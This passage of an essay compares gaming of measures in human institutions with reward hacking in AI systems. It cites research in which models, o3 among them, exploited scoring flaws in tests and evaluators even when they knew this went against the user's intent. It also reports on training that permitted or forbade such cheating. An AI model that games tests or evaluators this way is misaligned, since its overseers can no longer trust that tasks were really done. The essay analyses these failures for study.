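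Clarke added that political institutions have checks and balances, and that people have common sense, which AI systems pursuing simple goals may lack. He also thought that tampering would be easier to catch in an institution, because outsiders can partly understand how it works. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that machine-learning systems are far easier to inspect than people, so replacing individual workers with them need not make an institution harder to understand. Another commenter pointed out that one can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page and check the answer with colleagues, but that it is harder to learn why an algorithm showed someone a post. Clarke agreed with Shah about replacing individuals but suspected that an institution designed around AI systems might look quite different and be harder to understand.

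AI developers have a clear advantage over governments because they can put the same system in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail to see what difference it makes. A health minister cannot rerun 2001 with a different waiting-time target. Developers can also retrain a system that fails and explain to it what a measure is for.

Explaining a measure's purpose would help most with good-faith failures. A system told why its designers were counting hours of company might flag a plan for 60 hours a week. Whether an explanation would prevent gaming is less clear, because the people who gamed measures in institutions usually knew the measures' purpose. Teachers in Chicago knew what the tests were for, and the rat farmers of Hanoi presumably knew that the city wanted fewer rats.

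### Understanding a target and acting on it

Current AI systems can also often identify what a target is for, but this does not always stop them from gaming it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 model exploited scoring flaws during tests in 2025. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating on one timed task fitted the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times.

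Understanding the evaluator may even make gaming possible. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examined models on programming tasks where they could pass the test without solving the problem. Models exploited this only once they showed measurable signs of having learned how the evaluator worked. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, had the strongest signs of this in one set of comparisons, at 0.82, but it cheated less than the other models trained to follow instructions, at a rate of 0.48. The paper's explanation is that instruction training improved the model's understanding of the evaluator, while safety training partly stopped it from acting on that understanding. A rate of 0.48 is still high, but the result suggests that training can make a model less likely to use an exploit it has identified.

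More training on a faulty reward is not enough to correct the behavior it produces. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reused a set of small simulated worlds, built for AI safety research, where the visible reward differs from what the designers want. Reinforcement learning did not correct the language models' failures, and the paper concludes that these failures are a structural result of optimizing proxies with capable models. This is unsurprising if the models were trained on the faulty reward, because more training would reinforce the fault. The result does not show that a better reward or separate safety training would also fail.

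A model's statements about cheating are also a poor guide to its behavior. Jose and Stastny trained a model to describe reward hacking favorably, but it still misbehaved more widely once it learned to cheat. Permitting reward hacking in the training instructions, however, limited the spread.

Developers can also forbid the cheating. The instructions in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) range from a request to exploit the tests, on the grounds that this helps researchers, to a warning that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do so. A prohibition states the designers' purpose more honestly than permission does. But if cheating is still rewarded, a model that cheats is being trained to disobey. The same would happen if a developer told a system that friendship mattered more than hours of company, but rewarded it only for the hours.
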